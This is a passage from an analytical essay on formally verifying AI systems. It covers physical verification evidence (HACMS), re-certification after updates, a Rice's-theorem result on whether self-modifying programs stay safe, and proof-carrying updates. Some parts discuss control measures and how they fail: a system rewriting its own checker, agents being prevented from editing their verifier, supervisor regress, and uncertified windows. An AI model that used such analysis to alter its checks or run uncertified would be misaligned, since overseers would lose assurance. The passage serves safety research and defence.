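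The closest thing to a physical example is HACMS, an older programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew. Ammann cites this as evidence that the method works in principle. The result weakens the claim that proofs never apply to physical systems, but the proofs covered the software's behaviour, not whether the helicopter would crash.

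Omohundro would have better evidence if someone deployed a physical device with a published world model and a proved claim about injuries or damage. Independent engineers would have to measure whether the device's surroundings stay within the model's assumptions over several years, including when people try to break the device. A few such devices in different industries would show that the method isn't limited to one favorable case.

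Dickson's view would gain support if verified devices repeatedly failed because of something their models omitted, or if models had to become so broad that no useful system could pass verification. Now that AI has made proofs easy to write, a continued lack of verified physical systems would also count as support, since the difficulty of writing proofs could no longer explain it. ARIA's retreat from physical applications is only weak evidence for Dickson, because the agency gave other reasons for it.

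### After an update

Smaller changes than retraining, such as a new graphics driver, a switch from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, or an extra tool for an agent, can also mean that the proof no longer covers the system. A reviewer can record fingerprints of the weights, code and settings when the proof is complete and compare them with those of the running system. If something has changed, the developer has to prove the claim again or show that the old proof still applies, as SafeAdapt does for weights that stay inside a certified box.

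Some systems may also modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves a theorem about predicting whether safety will survive such a change. Let U be a rule that a computer can follow and that turns any program x into its next version, U(x). Let P be a property of what a program computes. The theorem assumes that:

- what U(x) computes depends only on what x computes, and not on how its code is written
- a program that never gives any output lacks P, and so does its next version
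- at least one program has P while its next version lacks it.

Then no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether U(x) has P exactly when x does.

The proof applies Rice's theorem again. By the first assumption, whether a program has the same status as its next version depends only on what the program computes. The silent program has this property and the program in the third assumption doesn't, so no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

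Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe, but the paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow from its theorem. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps the program's answer to the input 0 but stops it from answering any other input. The theorem applies to this update, yet it is easy to tell whether a safe program will stay safe, because the update always makes it unsafe.

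The conclusion is true for some other updates. Suppose the update goes through a program's answers to inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and makes the program silent on the first input it answers with 1 and on every later input. A program that answers every input then stays safe only if it never answers 1. For any program M, there is a program that answers 1 on input n if M halts at step n, and 0 otherwise. Predicting whether this program stays safe would reveal whether M ever halts.

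The theorem rules out a general procedure for all programs, but one system may still have a proof that one particular change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The file agent is a counterexample. If its harness checks every path and updates can't change the harness, the language model can change every week and every version of the agent will still obey the text version of the folder rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply when only certain changes are permitted, but says that this restriction takes away some of the system's capacity to improve itself. The file agent loses little of that capacity, since everything except the path check can still improve.

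### Changes that carry a proof

A system can also require each change to come with a proof that the new version satisfies P. If the first version is safe and a sound checker examines every proof, then every later version is safe by induction. The system will have to reject some harmless improvements because nobody can find a proof for them, just as the Checker rejected some harmless programs.

The system must not be able to rewrite its checker. AI Founders draws the same lesson from the Signal project, where the agents' output was trustworthy only because they couldn't edit the program that checked it. Before replacing its checker, the system would need a proof that the new one is sound, meaning that it accepts only true statements. Because of Gödel's theorem, the system can't prove this about a checker that accepts all of the system's own proofs. It may be able to approve a checker for a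 weaker formal system, but then each replacement would be weaker than the last.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by another AI leads to an endless regress, since a supervisor able to audit a general AI must be equally general and would need its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this because it only has to confirm that each step of a given proof follows the rules, not predict what the new version will do. It can therefore be a small program that never changes.

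Checking still takes time, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that a new version runs without a certificate if it starts work before its verification ends. With weekly updates and a one-day verification, the system would be uncertified for a seventh of the time. Gumbau Mezquita proposes halting the system until the check is complete, but the developer can usually keep the old, certified version running instead. That is harder when the update repairs a security hole that attackers already know about, because the old version's certificate may not cover that attack. The developer then has to choose between running a version with a known fault, running a new version without a proof, and switching the system off for a day.
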